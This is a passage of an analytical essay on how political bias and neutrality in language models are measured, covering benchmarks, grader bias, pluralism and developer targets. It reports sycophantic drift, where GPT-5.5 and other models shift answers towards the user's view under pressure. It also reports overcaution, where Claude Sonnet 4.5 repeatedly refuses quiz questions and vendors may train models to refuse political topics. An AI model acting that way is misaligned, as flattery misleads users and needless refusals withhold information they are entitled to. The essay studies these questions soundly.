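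The word limit doesn't explain why the results lean left, however. It should have cut left- and right-leaning arguments alike, yet GPT-5.5 gave only right-leaning arguments in just one answer. In the replication's fairest condition, the lean was much smaller than the *Post*'s headline figure, but 15 of 95 answers still gave only left-leaning arguments, while no more than three gave only right-leaning ones.

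The scoring rule matters as much as the format. A model can mention both sides and still recommend the left-wing policy every time, and the *Post*'s rule would count each answer as balanced. The replication therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 score the same answers under stricter rules:

| Share of answers with | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Only left-leaning arguments | 15.8% | 0% |
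| Some preference for left-leaning arguments | 72.6% | 29.5% |
| An overall position left of centre | 67.4% | 15.8% |

Both rows are based on the same GPT-5.5 answers. A newspaper could accurately report from the first row that the model usually gives both sides, or from the second that it usually favours the left.

### Measuring the distance to political parties

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with political parties before the Swedish election of September 2026. It adapted a method that *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) developed from real users' requests for writing help. The study combined 107 policy proposals, such as adopting the euro, with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech or a social media post. Each request had a neutral, a positive and a negative version, which made 24,717 requests per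 model and 148,302 in total.

Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the texts into refusals and five levels from "only pro" (+2) to "only con" (−2). A model's position on a proposal is the average over its texts for the neutral requests. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, for instance, Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts that were only pro, 1 mostly pro, 25 neutral, 17 mostly con and 20 only con, and refused 3 times. Leaving out the refusals, its position is

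$$b = \frac{2 \times 11 + 1 - 17 - 2 \times 20}{74} \approx -0.46.$$

The eight parties in parliament had stated or been assigned positions of −2, −1, +1 or +2 on 97 of the proposals in voting-advice tools. The distance between model $m$ and party $p$ is

$$D_{mp} = \frac{1}{97}\sum_{i=1}^{97} |b_{mi} - p_{pi}|,$$

where $b_{mi}$ and $p_{pi}$ are their positions on proposal $i$. The centre-left Social Democrats were closest to all six models, at distances of 1.45 to 1.52, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes the models as usually near the middle of Swedish politics.

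The distances are weak evidence for that description. A model that wrote only balanced texts would have a position of 0 on every issue, so its distance from a party would be the average strength of that party's positions, regardless of their direction. That average is 1 for a party whose positions are all mild and 2 for one whose positions are all strong. Every distance in the study lies within this range, between 1.45 and 1.92. The Social Democrats might therefore be closest because they take milder positions than other parties, even if the model takes no position. Subtracting the distance an always-neutral model would have from each party would help to distinguish neutrality from agreement.

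The "neutral" requests also leaned toward support. Bruinsma and colleagues cite a request for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. No model opposed any proposal in most of its texts. The five models other than Grok supported two proposals that point in opposite political directions, scoring +0.83 on average for a third legal gender and +0.79 for repealing the Gender Recognition Act. This looks more like compliance with the request than a view about gender, and it moves every model closer to parties that agree with many of the proposals.

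The comparison between models is more reliable because all six received the same requests. Grok's texts strongly supported making health and education staff report undocumented migrants (+1.22), while the other models' texts averaged almost exactly neutral (−0.03). Grok's texts were also more conservative on both gender proposals and on several questions about crime and deportation. GPT differed from the others by producing mostly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 proposals.

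All of this depends on Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels. The researchers selected 540 texts for two people to code as a check on the labels, but published before that check was finished. It should help that the labels record support for a proposal rather than whether a text is left-wing, which models have trouble judging. When Sakhawat and colleagues had models label news articles, the models often called neutral articles left-leaning. They correctly identified 19.2% of far-left articles but only 2.0% of far-right ones.

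### How one model can pass and fail

Two other tests help show how far results can diverge. The company Vetto had a simulated user hold conversations of 26 to 30 messages with each model, and a panel of four models judged whether the model being tested stayed neutral. The most common failure was drifting towards the user's view under pressure. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* reports that researchers tested chatbots with political quizzes that place people on a partisan scale.

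| Model | Good result | Poor result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | *Washington Post*: both sides in 93% of answers, the best of six | Vetto: passed 30% of single runs, the worst of five |
| Grok (2025) | Anthropic: 96% of pairs even-handed | Hall: the furthest left in the public's view |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI: about 30% less biased than its predecessors | Anthropic: 89% of pairs even-handed, fifth of six |
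| ChatGPT's model (mid-2026) | Bruinsma and colleagues: mostly neutral texts on 77 of 107 proposals | *Washington Post*: only left-leaning arguments in 80% of answers |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic: refused 3% of requests | Brookings: repeatedly refused quiz questions |

The model versions may differ in the rows for Grok and ChatGPT, and the prompts and graders differ throughout. Even with the same version and grader, a model could get opposite results because the tests reward different things.

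A model might say "yes" whenever someone asks whether the city should cap rents, but write equally good essays for and against on request. It could do very well on Anthropic's test, since most of the tasks ask for help with a given position. It would lose marks from OpenAI's grader for expressing a personal opinion, and the *Post* would count a "yes" backed only by tenants' arguments as left-only. A model that answers every request about rent control with the same summary of both sides would do well under the *Post*'s rule. But that summary would be useless to a landlord who needed a speech for a council meeting, and if the model did write a speech for the tenants, Anthropic's grader should mark the pair as uneven.

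Each of these ideals has merit. Equal help matters most to someone who already has a position and wants to argue for it. An undecided voter benefits more from seeing both sides, and perceived fairness matters to a company that wants customers from both parties. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) calls true political neutrality impossible and offers eight techniques for approximating it. Developers who call a model "unbiased" should therefore say which of these ideals they mean.

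### False balance

A test that rewards two-sided answers may encourage models to make bad claims look respectable, which critics call false balance. In the *Post*'s test, only Gemini offered an argument for conquering new territory, saying it could strengthen the US economy, and offering that argument helps a model's score. The Decoder objects that some of the test's right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights. Hall recalls that in February 2024, someone asked Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had harmed society more, and it said that this was for each individual to decide.

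Paired tests have a version of the same problem. One of Anthropic's tasks is to give the research that supports a position. Suppose one prompt is for research showing that immigrants in the United States are more likely to be in prison than people born there, and its partner is for research showing that they are less likely to be. An honest model can cite decades of census data in the second answer and very little in the first. If the grader compares the amount of evidence, the honest model fails and a model that pads the weaker case passes. Anthropic's criteria for analysis include accuracy, which should protect the honest model if the grader has the facts right and gives them enough weight.

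Test builders can reply that they reward balance only on questions that warrant it. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only on matters with several legitimate viewpoints, and Westwood, Grimmer and Hall chose questions that facts alone can't settle. The replication of the *Post*'s test dropped questions on which too few supporters of either party took the expected side. These restrictions remove the worst cases, but someone still has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate. The replication's filter relies on popularity, much like Bailey's behavioural criterion for the classroom, so a false belief about immigrants and prison would pass if 30% of Republicans held it and enough Democrats rejected it.

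The objection is weaker on questions of value. Alibaba's answer on the death penalty left out victims' families, and no fact about the death penalty makes the answer more accurate without them. Someone who defends a one-sided answer on such a question needs a moral argument for it. Hall suggests testing separately whether a model states settled facts plainly and whether it can tell factual claims from value judgements. Separate scores for settled facts and disputed values would show whether a model's one-sided answers are on questions where the evidence supports only one side.

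### Should models grade models?

Hall objects to OpenAI and Anthropic using their own models as graders. If training gave a model a political bias, the model may fail to detect that bias in other answers, just as partisan people rarely think they are biased. He also says the public won't trust a company's grading of its own product, and compares the practice to letting students grade their own exams.

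Having people grade every answer would be impractical. Anthropic's comparison of six models involved 8,100 pairs of answers, and Hall concedes that large surveys cost too much to repeat regularly. People aren't neutral graders either, as the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' ratings shows. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 slightly higher scores than it gave itself, which is some evidence that models don't simply favour their own answers.

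Neither that evidence nor Anthropic's use of GPT-5 as a second grader rules out a bias that models from different companies share. Such a bias could make the models look better or worse than they are. For example, a grader that mistook neutral texts for left-leaning ones, as Sakhawat's models often did, would exaggerate a left-wing lean. Hall's point about trust applies even if the grades are accurate, though an outside organisation could address it by running the same test with published code.

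A sensible compromise is to let models do most of the grading and have people check and correct them. Maia Polo and colleagues built a statistical framework for relating model judgements to human ones. For political tests, the people should come from both parties and judge the same answers as the model.

Researchers can also test a grader by planting a bias in the essays it grades. They could take 200 pairs of essays that Democrats and Republicans both consider equally good, then delete the strongest argument from the left-wing essay in 100 pairs and from the right-wing essay in the other 100. A fair grader should detect deletions from either side about equally often. If it detected 80% of the deletions from left-wing essays but only 50% of those from right-wing ones, a model biased against the right would get a better score than one equally biased against the left.

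## When is disagreement misalignment, and when is it legitimate pluralism?

A model is misaligned when its behaviour departs from a target that someone has set for it, so "the model is misaligned on rent control" means little until the critic names the target. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about the whole field. It calls "alignment" an empty signifier, a term that attracts wide support because nobody has fixed its meaning. Researchers have used "alignment" to mean matching what people want, what they intend, or what they would prefer under ideal conditions.

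Disputes about political answers often involve five targets: the truth, the developer's published rules, the user's wishes, a population's opinions, and the range of reasonable views. Suppose 55% of a city's residents want to cap rents and 45% don't. One model always answers "yes" and gives the tenants' case, while another sets out both cases without a verdict.

| Target | Always "yes", with the tenants' case | Both cases, no verdict |
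|---|---|---|
| Truth | Only the supporting facts can be checked | Only the supporting facts can be checked |
| OpenAI's default rules | Misses | Meets |
| Wishes of a user who wants a speech for a cap | Meets | Misses |
| Residents' opinions | Matches the majority, misses the 55–45 split | Gives no "yes" or "no" to compare |
| Range of reasonable views | Misses | Meets |

Someone who calls the first model misaligned and someone who calls it helpful may both be right, because they may be judging it by different rows. On factual questions, being accurate can also conflict with matching public opinion. The correct answer about immigrants' imprisonment rates, for example, differs from what many Americans believe.

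Models that label texts also need a target. Kirk and colleagues distinguish prescriptive definitions, under which annotators apply one detailed reading, from descriptive ones, under which they use their own. If a prescriptive codebook classifies the rent-control article as "centre", a model that labels it "left" misses the target. Under a descriptive codebook, the target is the spread of annotators' readings, as with a soft label, so a model that predicts "centre" with certainty misses it. Researchers don't always choose between the two. Kirk and colleagues cite an early paper on learning from human preferences that, on the same page, describes judging summaries as subjective and discusses disagreement about them as noise.

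### Three kinds of pluralism

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to respect a range of views. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, summarise them:

- *Overton pluralism*: the model presents the reasonable views together in one answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of positions that the public treats as acceptable at a given time.
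- *Steerable pluralism*: the model adopts a particular view when a user asks for it.
- *Distributional pluralism*: over many answers, the model expresses each view as often as a given population holds it.

The distributional kind requires a measure of the distance between two sets of shares. A simple one is the total variation distance,

$$\text{TV}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the population that chooses option $k$ and $q_k$ is the share of the model's answers that do. It runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for shares with no overlap. For the model that always says "yes" to the rent cap, the distance is ½(|0.55 − 1| + |0.45 − 0|) = 0.45.

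| Model's behaviour | Distance from the 55–45 split | Views covered in one answer | Agreement with a random resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.45 | 1 of 2 | 55% |
| "Yes" 55% of the time, "no" 45% | 0 | 1 of 2 | 50.5% |
| Both cases, no verdict | Undefined | 2 of 2 | Undefined |

Suppose 55% of people support a policy and 45% oppose it. A model that always says "yes" agrees with 55% of them, the highest rate possible for a model that doesn't know each person's view. A model that matches the split by saying "yes" 55% of the time agrees with only 50.5% on average (0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505), because it often gives a supporter a "no" and an opponent a "yes". A researcher who scores models by agreement with individuals will therefore prefer the first model, even though it does badly on distributional pluralism.

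Testing for steerable pluralism requires a second prompt, because the table doesn't measure it. If the first model writes a good speech against the cap when a landlord asks for one, it is fully steerable on this question, and its constant "yes" is only a default. If it keeps arguing for the cap, it fails to do what the landlord asked.

When answer options have an order, total variation distance discards useful information by ignoring it. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) gives the example of a survey question on whether the US government should make more spending on education a priority. The public answered "a top priority" (53.8%), "important, but not a top priority" (34.0%), "a lower priority" (8.2%) and "should not be done" (3.9%). A model that always chose "a lower priority" would be at a total variation distance of 0.92 from the public, and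 one that always chose "should not be done" would be at 0.96. Wasserstein distance measures how many steps, on average, a model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the public's. It is 1.5 steps for the first model and 2.4 for the second, which better reflects how much further the second is from most people.

The three kinds of pluralism suit different uses. For distributional pluralism, Jo gives the example of a Californian who wants to know how the state will vote on a ballot measure. That person needs a model that reproduces the split in opinion. But the same model would be a poor source of advice, because a resident who asked whether to support the rent cap would get an answer chosen at random.

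### Can a model match a population's opinions?

Two datasets from 2023 made this question measurable. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built OpinionQA from about 1,500 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans, and compared models' answers with those of the public and of demographic groups. The models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change, and this gap remained when the researchers asked models to answer as a member of a particular group. Models trained on human feedback leaned left. GlobalOpinionQA, by Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, extended the method to other countries. According to a summary by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, models' answers were closest to Western opinion, and asking models to answer as people from another country could produce harmful stereotypes.

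Newer models have replaced the ones in those studies, but the datasets are still in use. Jo trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, to reproduce the share of respondents who chose each answer in OpinionQA. The mean Wasserstein distance between the model's answer distribution and the respondents' was 0.22 before training. Afterwards it was 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on held-out questions, so the model had learned something about American opinion beyond the answers it had seen.

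Much of the original gap came from overconfidence or underconfidence. Jo also tried changing the model's temperature, a setting that spreads its probabilities more evenly or concentrates them on the most likely answer without changing their order. Using the best temperature for each question reduced the distance to 0.11 without any training. This shows that a model can rank the options reasonably and still miss the population's distribution of answers because it is overconfident, like the model that always answers "yes" to the rent cap. The method isn't usable in practice, because finding the best temperature requires knowing the survey result.

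Training on one subject also improved the match on nearly all the others. Training on politics or on Covid produced some of the largest gains, in both cases on trust in institutions. Jo's explanation, which seems likely, is that opinions on these subjects are correlated.

The side effects were harder to predict. After training on OpinionQA, the model did worse on a general-knowledge test in almost all the subjects Jo reports. A second copy, trained to match answers from the game show *Family Feud*, improved on the same test, but its jokes stopped before the punchline.

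Jo couldn't distinguish the free-form answers of the model trained on OpinionQA from those of the untrained model, including answers about the death penalty and universal healthcare. Jo mentions this only briefly, but it may be the most important result for political chatbots. The trained model had learned to choose the letters A to D in the right proportions, so a developer who reported its improved survey score as evidence of a more representative chatbot would be wrong. Larger models would need their free-form answers checked in the same way.

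### How much of the range do models cover?

Poole-Dayan and colleagues measured Overton pluralism by asking people whether they felt represented. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, a sample representative by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person wrote down a view on three of 60 questions, then rated how well the answers of eight models represented that view, from 1 to 5. Participants also voted on one another's statements, and the researchers grouped people who voted alike. Each group counts as one viewpoint, and a model covers that viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4 ("mostly represented"). The Overton score is the average share of viewpoints covered,

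$$\text{Overton score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{c_i}{v_i},$$

where question $i$ has $v_i$ viewpoints and the model covers $c_i$ of them. On gun control the researchers found six viewpoints. An answer that covered only the call for stricter laws (61% of participants) and one mixed position (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33. A weighted version counts each viewpoint by its share of people and would give the same answer 0.66.

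The eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored between 0.35 and 0.41, with an average of 0.39. Covering only one viewpoint per question would have scored 0.169, which implies about six viewpoints per question, so a typical answer satisfied a little over two of them. On the weighted version, the models averaged 0.48. Satisfying only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.524, which only DeepSeek V3 beat. The models often failed to satisfy even the largest group, so they were not simply siding with the majority.

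The models probably did better than the gap between 0.39 and a perfect score of 1 suggests. If an answer gives six viewpoints equal space, five-sixths of it covers views that any given reader doesn't hold, and some readers will rate it below "mostly represented" for that reason. Even if a viewpoint counted as covered whenever any of the eight models satisfied its holders, the score would be only 0.687. Nobody knows how high a single readable answer could score, so comparisons between models are more informative than the distance from 1.

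Fifteen of the questions came from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study of perceived slant, so the two ideals can be compared. OpenAI's o4-mini covered the most viewpoints on these questions, but the public had rated it the second most slanted model. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest a trade-off, because a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while representing hardly anyone, and an answer with several distinct views can seem biased. This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation of −0.41 across seven models, and chance would produce one at least that strong about a third of the time.

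The researchers also tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict people's ratings well enough to replace expensive surveys. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between human and predicted scores, but they replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time, so seven of the eight scores in each comparison still came from people. When all eight models are ranked by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26, so the predictions can't yet safely replace surveys. The correlation is this low mainly because Gemini's predictions put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while people's ratings put it seventh.

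### Which disagreements are reasonable?

Overton pluralism depends on deciding which views are reasonable, and the best-known account of reasonable disagreement is John Rawls's. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that free institutions will always produce such disagreement. The evidence on important questions is complex, people give the same considerations different weight, and their experiences lead them to different judgements. Because of these obstacles, which Rawls called the burdens of judgement, a landlord and a tenants' organiser can disagree about rent control without either being stupid or selfish. Rawls distinguished reasonable disagreement from disagreement caused by prejudice, ignorance or self-interest, much as Plank separates human label variation from annotators' errors.

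Critics can object to applying Rawls to chatbots. He was writing mainly about disagreements over religion and moral philosophy, and he hoped that citizens could still agree on basic principles of justice, but many disputes put to a chatbot are about justice itself. A defender could reply that the burdens of judgement, Rawls's term for the sources of reasonable disagreement, affect those disputes too. This reply seems right for rent control, where people weigh tenants' security against owners' rights. It is weaker for slavery, because Rawls would not have counted a view that denies people equal basic liberties as reasonable.

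The other step extends Rawls's argument from citizens to companies. His argument limits what a state may impose by force, but it leaves a newspaper columnist free to argue for rent control every week. Concluding that a chatbot may not do the same requires a further claim about influence. Hall makes one in *AI's Political Architecture*, arguing that people treat AI as an adviser rather than a broadcaster and can't easily see the assumptions behind its answers. That is a good reason for caution in a product with hundreds of millions of users, but it is an empirical claim about persuasion that Rawls's philosophy doesn't supply.

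Sorensen and colleagues use a looser test of reasonableness than Rawls does. As Poole-Dayan and colleagues quote it, an answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Meeting either condition is enough, so a model would have to present the belief that immigrants are more likely to be in prison as reasonable because many people agree with it, even though it fails the evidence condition. Poole-Dayan and colleagues limit this problem by choosing questions about values. Anyone who applies their score to factual questions should drop the popular agreement condition.

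### Does matching people reproduce their prejudices?

Polling on interracial marriage gives critics of distributional pluralism a stronger version of this objection. In 1958, Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people. By 2021, 94% did. A model that matched public opinion perfectly in 1958 would have received a perfect score under distributional pluralism while condemning such marriages in nearly all its answers.

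Defenders can reply that describing an opinion isn't the same as endorsing it. A historian who asks how Americans in 1958 would have answered needs the 4% figure. This reply works for surveys and simulations, where everyone understands that the model represents a population, but not when a user asks what is right, because the user has no way of knowing that the answer is a sample from a survey.

The objection also bears on Xu and colleagues, who value variation in labels for its own sake. Their definition of variation excludes carelessness and misunderstood instructions, but not prejudice, so it includes the label of an annotator who attentively and sincerely rates a racist post as harmless. The measures they propose don't solve the problem either. One of them, minority regret, is how much less a minority benefits from a model than it would from one aligned to its own preferences, so a persecuted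 minority and a minority of bigots could have the same regret.

A narrower version of their position is defensible. Keeping the bigoted label in a dataset doesn't commit anyone to training a chatbot to repeat it, and deleting it would make it harder to study who holds the view. Xu and colleagues also suggest recruiting annotators from a stated target population, as surveys do, which would at least let readers see whose opinions a model had learned. But the fact that people sincerely hold this view doesn't justify having the model express it. That would require a judgement about the view itself, which a theory that treats all variation as valuable doesn't provide.

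### Can a model be nearly neutral?

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It* (Fisher et al., 2025) starts from the premise that developers cannot avoid making political choices. Someone has to select the training text, decide which questions count as political and choose the words for each side. But neutrality can come in degrees, as the philosopher Joseph Raz argued, so the paper recommends approximating it. Its techniques include declining to answer, presenting several reasonable views and having many models with different outlooks.

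Even though perfect neutrality doesn't exist, developers can sometimes tell which of two answers is more neutral. Replacing a loaded phrase such as "the Kiev regime" with "the Ukrainian government", and changing nothing else, makes a question more neutral by most people's standards. But people disagree about whether some other changes do, so developers can't rank all answers by neutrality. For example, adding three minority views to an answer might make more people feel represented but also make the answer look more slanted, as may have happened with o4-mini. Developers can't use Fisher's approach to tell whether such an answer is now closer to neutral.

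Relying on many models with different outlooks has a precedent in newspapers. Hall reports that almost 90% of American urban dailies that covered politics in 1870 advertised a party connection. Readers could find both sides by buying two papers. This approach currently looks weak for AI, because most leading models lean the same way and a user who consults only one chatbot never sees the others' answers.

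Developers can also use the impossibility of a neutral answer as an excuse. They can defend a model that always supports the rent cap by pointing out that support is a reasonable view, and make the same defence on one question after another, even if all the answers favour one party. A developer who accepts the model's support for the cap only because reasonable people disagree should be equally willing to ship a model that always opposes it. If they would treat that model as broken, their appeal to pluralism is not sincere. They want the model to support the cap, and they owe users an argument for that.

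A developer might argue, as Neuman and colleagues do, that models' usual political lean reflects defensible principles and needs no correction. That is a legitimate moral position, but it shouldn't be presented as pluralism, because it is a claim that one side is correct.

### Who sets the target?

In practice, companies set most of the targets. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values in situations their instructions don't cover. The guidance now follows five values, led by faithfulness to human intent. On politics, the main rule is that the model approaches questions objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because it thinks they want to hear it, according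 to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

In Timoneda's scripted conversations, GPT-5.5's answers about abortion moved towards each user's side, although users hadn't asked it to agree with them. This shift is clearly misalignment under the Model Spec's rule, even if it pleased some users.

In an earlier version of the Spec, published in October 2025, OpenAI (2025) explained what objectivity meant. On a moral question such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should give context without taking a stance, but if asked whether slavery should be legal, it should answer that slavery is wrong. It should also argue for any point on a spectrum of opinion when asked. In Sorensen's terms, OpenAI chose Overton pluralism as the default and steerable pluralism on request. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the 2026 revision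 similar to the previous version in philosophy and practice.

The October 2025 version of the Spec instructed the model to give each perspective on a topic attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". These two measures may roughly agree on rent control, but they conflict on the imprisonment of immigrants, where the evidence contradicts a widely accepted claim. A careful reader could resolve this case because another part of the Spec favoured the evidence on factual questions. But the instruction didn't settle cases where the evidence is mixed and public opinion is lopsided. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new examples in the 2026 revision have obvious answers, so the model can't learn from them what to do in hard cases.

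This vagueness makes departures hard to measure. In a separate project, OpenAI compared what people want with what the Spec requires. Participants ranked four possible answers to each prompt by their own preferences, and a reasoning model ranked the same answers by the Spec. OpenAI warns that the Spec leaves room for interpretation, so the model's ranking depends on which model applies it. That model had also learned from human preferences, which could make people's preferences and the Spec look closer than they are.

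OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says a core reason for the Spec is that a few people should not control AI. OpenAI still writes the Spec and decides what users may change, but publishing it lets outsiders hold the company to it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the Spec. The company also concedes that its models do not yet fully follow it.

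Anthropic published its principles for political answers in November 2025 and was still reporting even-handedness scores for new models in 2026. It wants Claude to avoid volunteering political opinions, to represent several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus", and to state each side's case in terms that side would accept. The second principle again raises the question of whose consensus counts. Customers who build products on Claude may set other political perspectives within Anthropic's usage policy, so a partisan answer in one of those products may be what the customer specified.

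Anthropic has also trained models on short descriptions of character traits, some of which can conflict with its other aims. One trait is answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. This could count against a plain statement about climate change, which many American readers would take as liberal, even though Anthropic's principles call for factual accuracy on every topic. Another trait is avoiding rhetoric that could unduly change people's political views, which is in tension with the aim of making the best case for most viewpoints on request. Anthropic describes this training as experimental and acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition.

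The US government sets a target for the language models it buys. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* recounts that President Trump's executive order of July 2025 barred "woke" AI from federal contracts. The order has two principles. "Truth-seeking" covers factual accuracy and honesty about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. The Office of Management and Budget's guidance from December 2025 relies largely on documents from the vendor and a way for users to report bad outputs. It gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procurement policies.

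The order's main example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, a cause associated with the left. Critics can fairly ask whether a rule against partisanship is itself neutral when it singles out one side's ideas. Supporters can answer that most models lean left, so a rule meant to correct that lean will name left-wing examples. That answer would justify the choice of examples but not uneven enforcement, and an agency could show good faith by also testing for right-wing slants.

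Before the guidance appeared, Hall worried that the order didn't define ideological bias or explain how to avoid government censorship. A vendor worried about losing a contract might also train its model to refuse political questions, which would protect the vendor but leave users with less information. Many people believe American broadcasters similarly avoided controversy in response to the Fairness Doctrine, which from 1949 to 1987 required stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views.

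These targets can conflict over a single product. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec gave the example of a developer who instructs the model to oppose affirmative action. Under OpenAI's rules, the model was correct to comply, even though the user might never learn of the instruction. In software sold to a federal agency, the same answer would probably breach the executive order, because the user did not ask for the slant and could not see where it came from.

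## How can a researcher find the cause of a gap?

Suppose a model labels 1,000 newspaper articles about housing as left, centre or right, and its label differs from the gold label on 220 of them. The 78% agreement rate doesn't show whether the model, the labels or the codebook is at fault. Six checks can separate these causes, and their order matters because each check removes cases that would make the next one harder to interpret.

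| Check | Result to look for | What that result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Classify the question | The label and the prompt ask the same thing | Two different questions |
| 2. Relabel the disputed articles blind | A balanced panel upholds the label | A label error |
| 3. Revise the codebook | A clearer rule settles the article | Two defensible labels |
| 4. Vary the prompt | The model's answer stays the same | An effect of the format |
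| 5. Swap the parties or groups named | The model's answer stays the same | A reaction to the name |
| 6. Count what remains by direction | Similar numbers on each side | A lean |

In the invented case, the question in both the codebook and the prompt is which side an article favours. If the question in the prompt had been which side the newspaper favours, the researcher would have had to correct the prompt and run the model again. Because the questions match, all 220 articles go on to the second check.

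When a model answers policy questions, the researcher can often stop after the first check, which is to find out what the label records. If a "no" on rent control records a party's position, the researcher can look it up in the manifesto. If it records only the labeller's opinion, the researcher can't call either answer an error until someone specifies what the model's answer should match. A panel can't relabel such an answer as right or wrong, but the prompt and name checks still work.

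### Relabelling the disputed articles

The researcher recruits six people: two who lean left, two who lean right and two who lean neither way. Each person chooses a label without seeing the original label or the model's, since seeing either would bias their judgement towards it. A label wins if at least five of the six choose it, so the winning label always has support from at least one person in each group.

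The panel chooses the model's label on 40 articles, so those are label errors. It upholds the original label on 50 and splits on the other 130.

The panel should also label some of the 780 articles where the model matched the human label. Otherwise the check can only raise the model's score, because nobody looks for articles that the model and the humans both got wrong. Suppose the panel reads a random 130 of them, mixed in with the disputed ones, and upholds the shared label on 115 but splits on the other 15. That suggests about 90 of the 780 have two defensible labels.

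### Revising the codebook

Some of the 130 splits may be due to a missing rule. Suppose the researcher reads the articles, notices that many quote campaigners at length, and adds a rule that a quotation counts towards an article's slant only if the writer endorses it. The panel and the model then label the 130 articles again. The panel now agrees on the original label for 12 of them, and the model gives the same answers as before on those 12. The panel has now upheld the original label on 62 articles and is still split on 118.

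Nakamura and colleagues, whose clearer codebook brought people and most recent models closer together, suggest a quicker way to find such gaps. They propose running several models, reading the texts on which the models disagree, and revising the rules until clearer instructions no longer resolve any disagreements. They warn against forcing agreement, for example by coding every unclear text as "no", because the labels may then stop measuring the concept.

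Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, also use disagreement between models to direct human review. They studied 1,260 public comments on a US rule about what shops must stock if they accept SNAP, the food benefit for people on low incomes. Four models recorded whether each comment supported the rule and what its main argument was. On support or opposition, the models matched human labels 91% to 96% of the time. They agreed much less about the arguments, even when the researchers gave them a list of 17 categories from nutrition experts:

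| | Models wrote their own themes | Models used the experts' list |
|---|---|---|
| All four chose the same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| They chose two different themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| They chose three or four | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| They disagreed about support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

A convenience store worker submitted a comment opposing the rule. GPT-5.4 labeled its theme as the burden on small stores, and Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled it as wasted stock. The comment makes both points, so an official who read only one model's summary would miss the other point. Najera and colleagues would therefore have people read the comments on which the models disagree, instead of trusting the model with the best accuracy score on everything.

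They also think that the experts' list suppressed disagreement without resolving it, whereas Nakamura and colleagues treat a similar fall in disagreement as progress. Either can happen. The rule about quotations resolves disagreement by giving coders information they needed, but a list that allows one theme per comment can hide disagreement by making coders leave out a comment's other arguments. A researcher can find out which has happened by asking coders whether the label they had to give describes the text.

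Models agree on the mistakes they share, so people who review only the texts where models disagree will miss those mistakes. Part of the human review should therefore cover randomly chosen texts. In a further test, one person labelled 40 comments, saw the models' labels and then changed 21 of their own, 9 of them to a theme that no model had initially proposed. This is a good way to discover readings, but the revised labels can't fairly test the models that influenced them.

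### Varying the prompt and swapping the names

The model may have given some of its answers only because of how the prompt presented the options. To check, the researcher reorders the options, replaces letters with numbers and tries several paraphrases, then takes the model's most common label for each article. On 25 articles, that label matches the original one, so the researcher attributes those disagreements to format. Of these, 17 are among the 62 articles with an upheld label and 8 are among the 118 with a split panel. That leaves 45 articles on which the model is wrong and 110 with two defensible labels. The 780 matching articles need the same test, because the format can also produce a match by chance.

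A model can give the same answer however the question is worded and still change it when a party is named. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, tested for this by taking an experiment first run on human coders and repeating it with four models, which newer ones have since replaced. They used 200 statements about immigration from Austrian party manifestos, such as a promise of "a modern and objective immigration policy". The models coded each statement as positive, neutral or negative about immigration, once with no party named and once under the name of each of four parties.

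Naming the Greens made the models 14 percentage points more likely on average to choose "positive", and naming the far-right Freedom Party made them 17 points more likely to choose "negative". The human coders had also reacted to these two names, but only the models reacted to the centre-left Social Democrats and, in some of the analyses, to the centre-right People's Party. GPT-4o's agreement with the human coders also varied with the name, from an alpha of 0.68 when the statements carried the Social Democrats' name to 0.37 when they carried the Freedom Party's.

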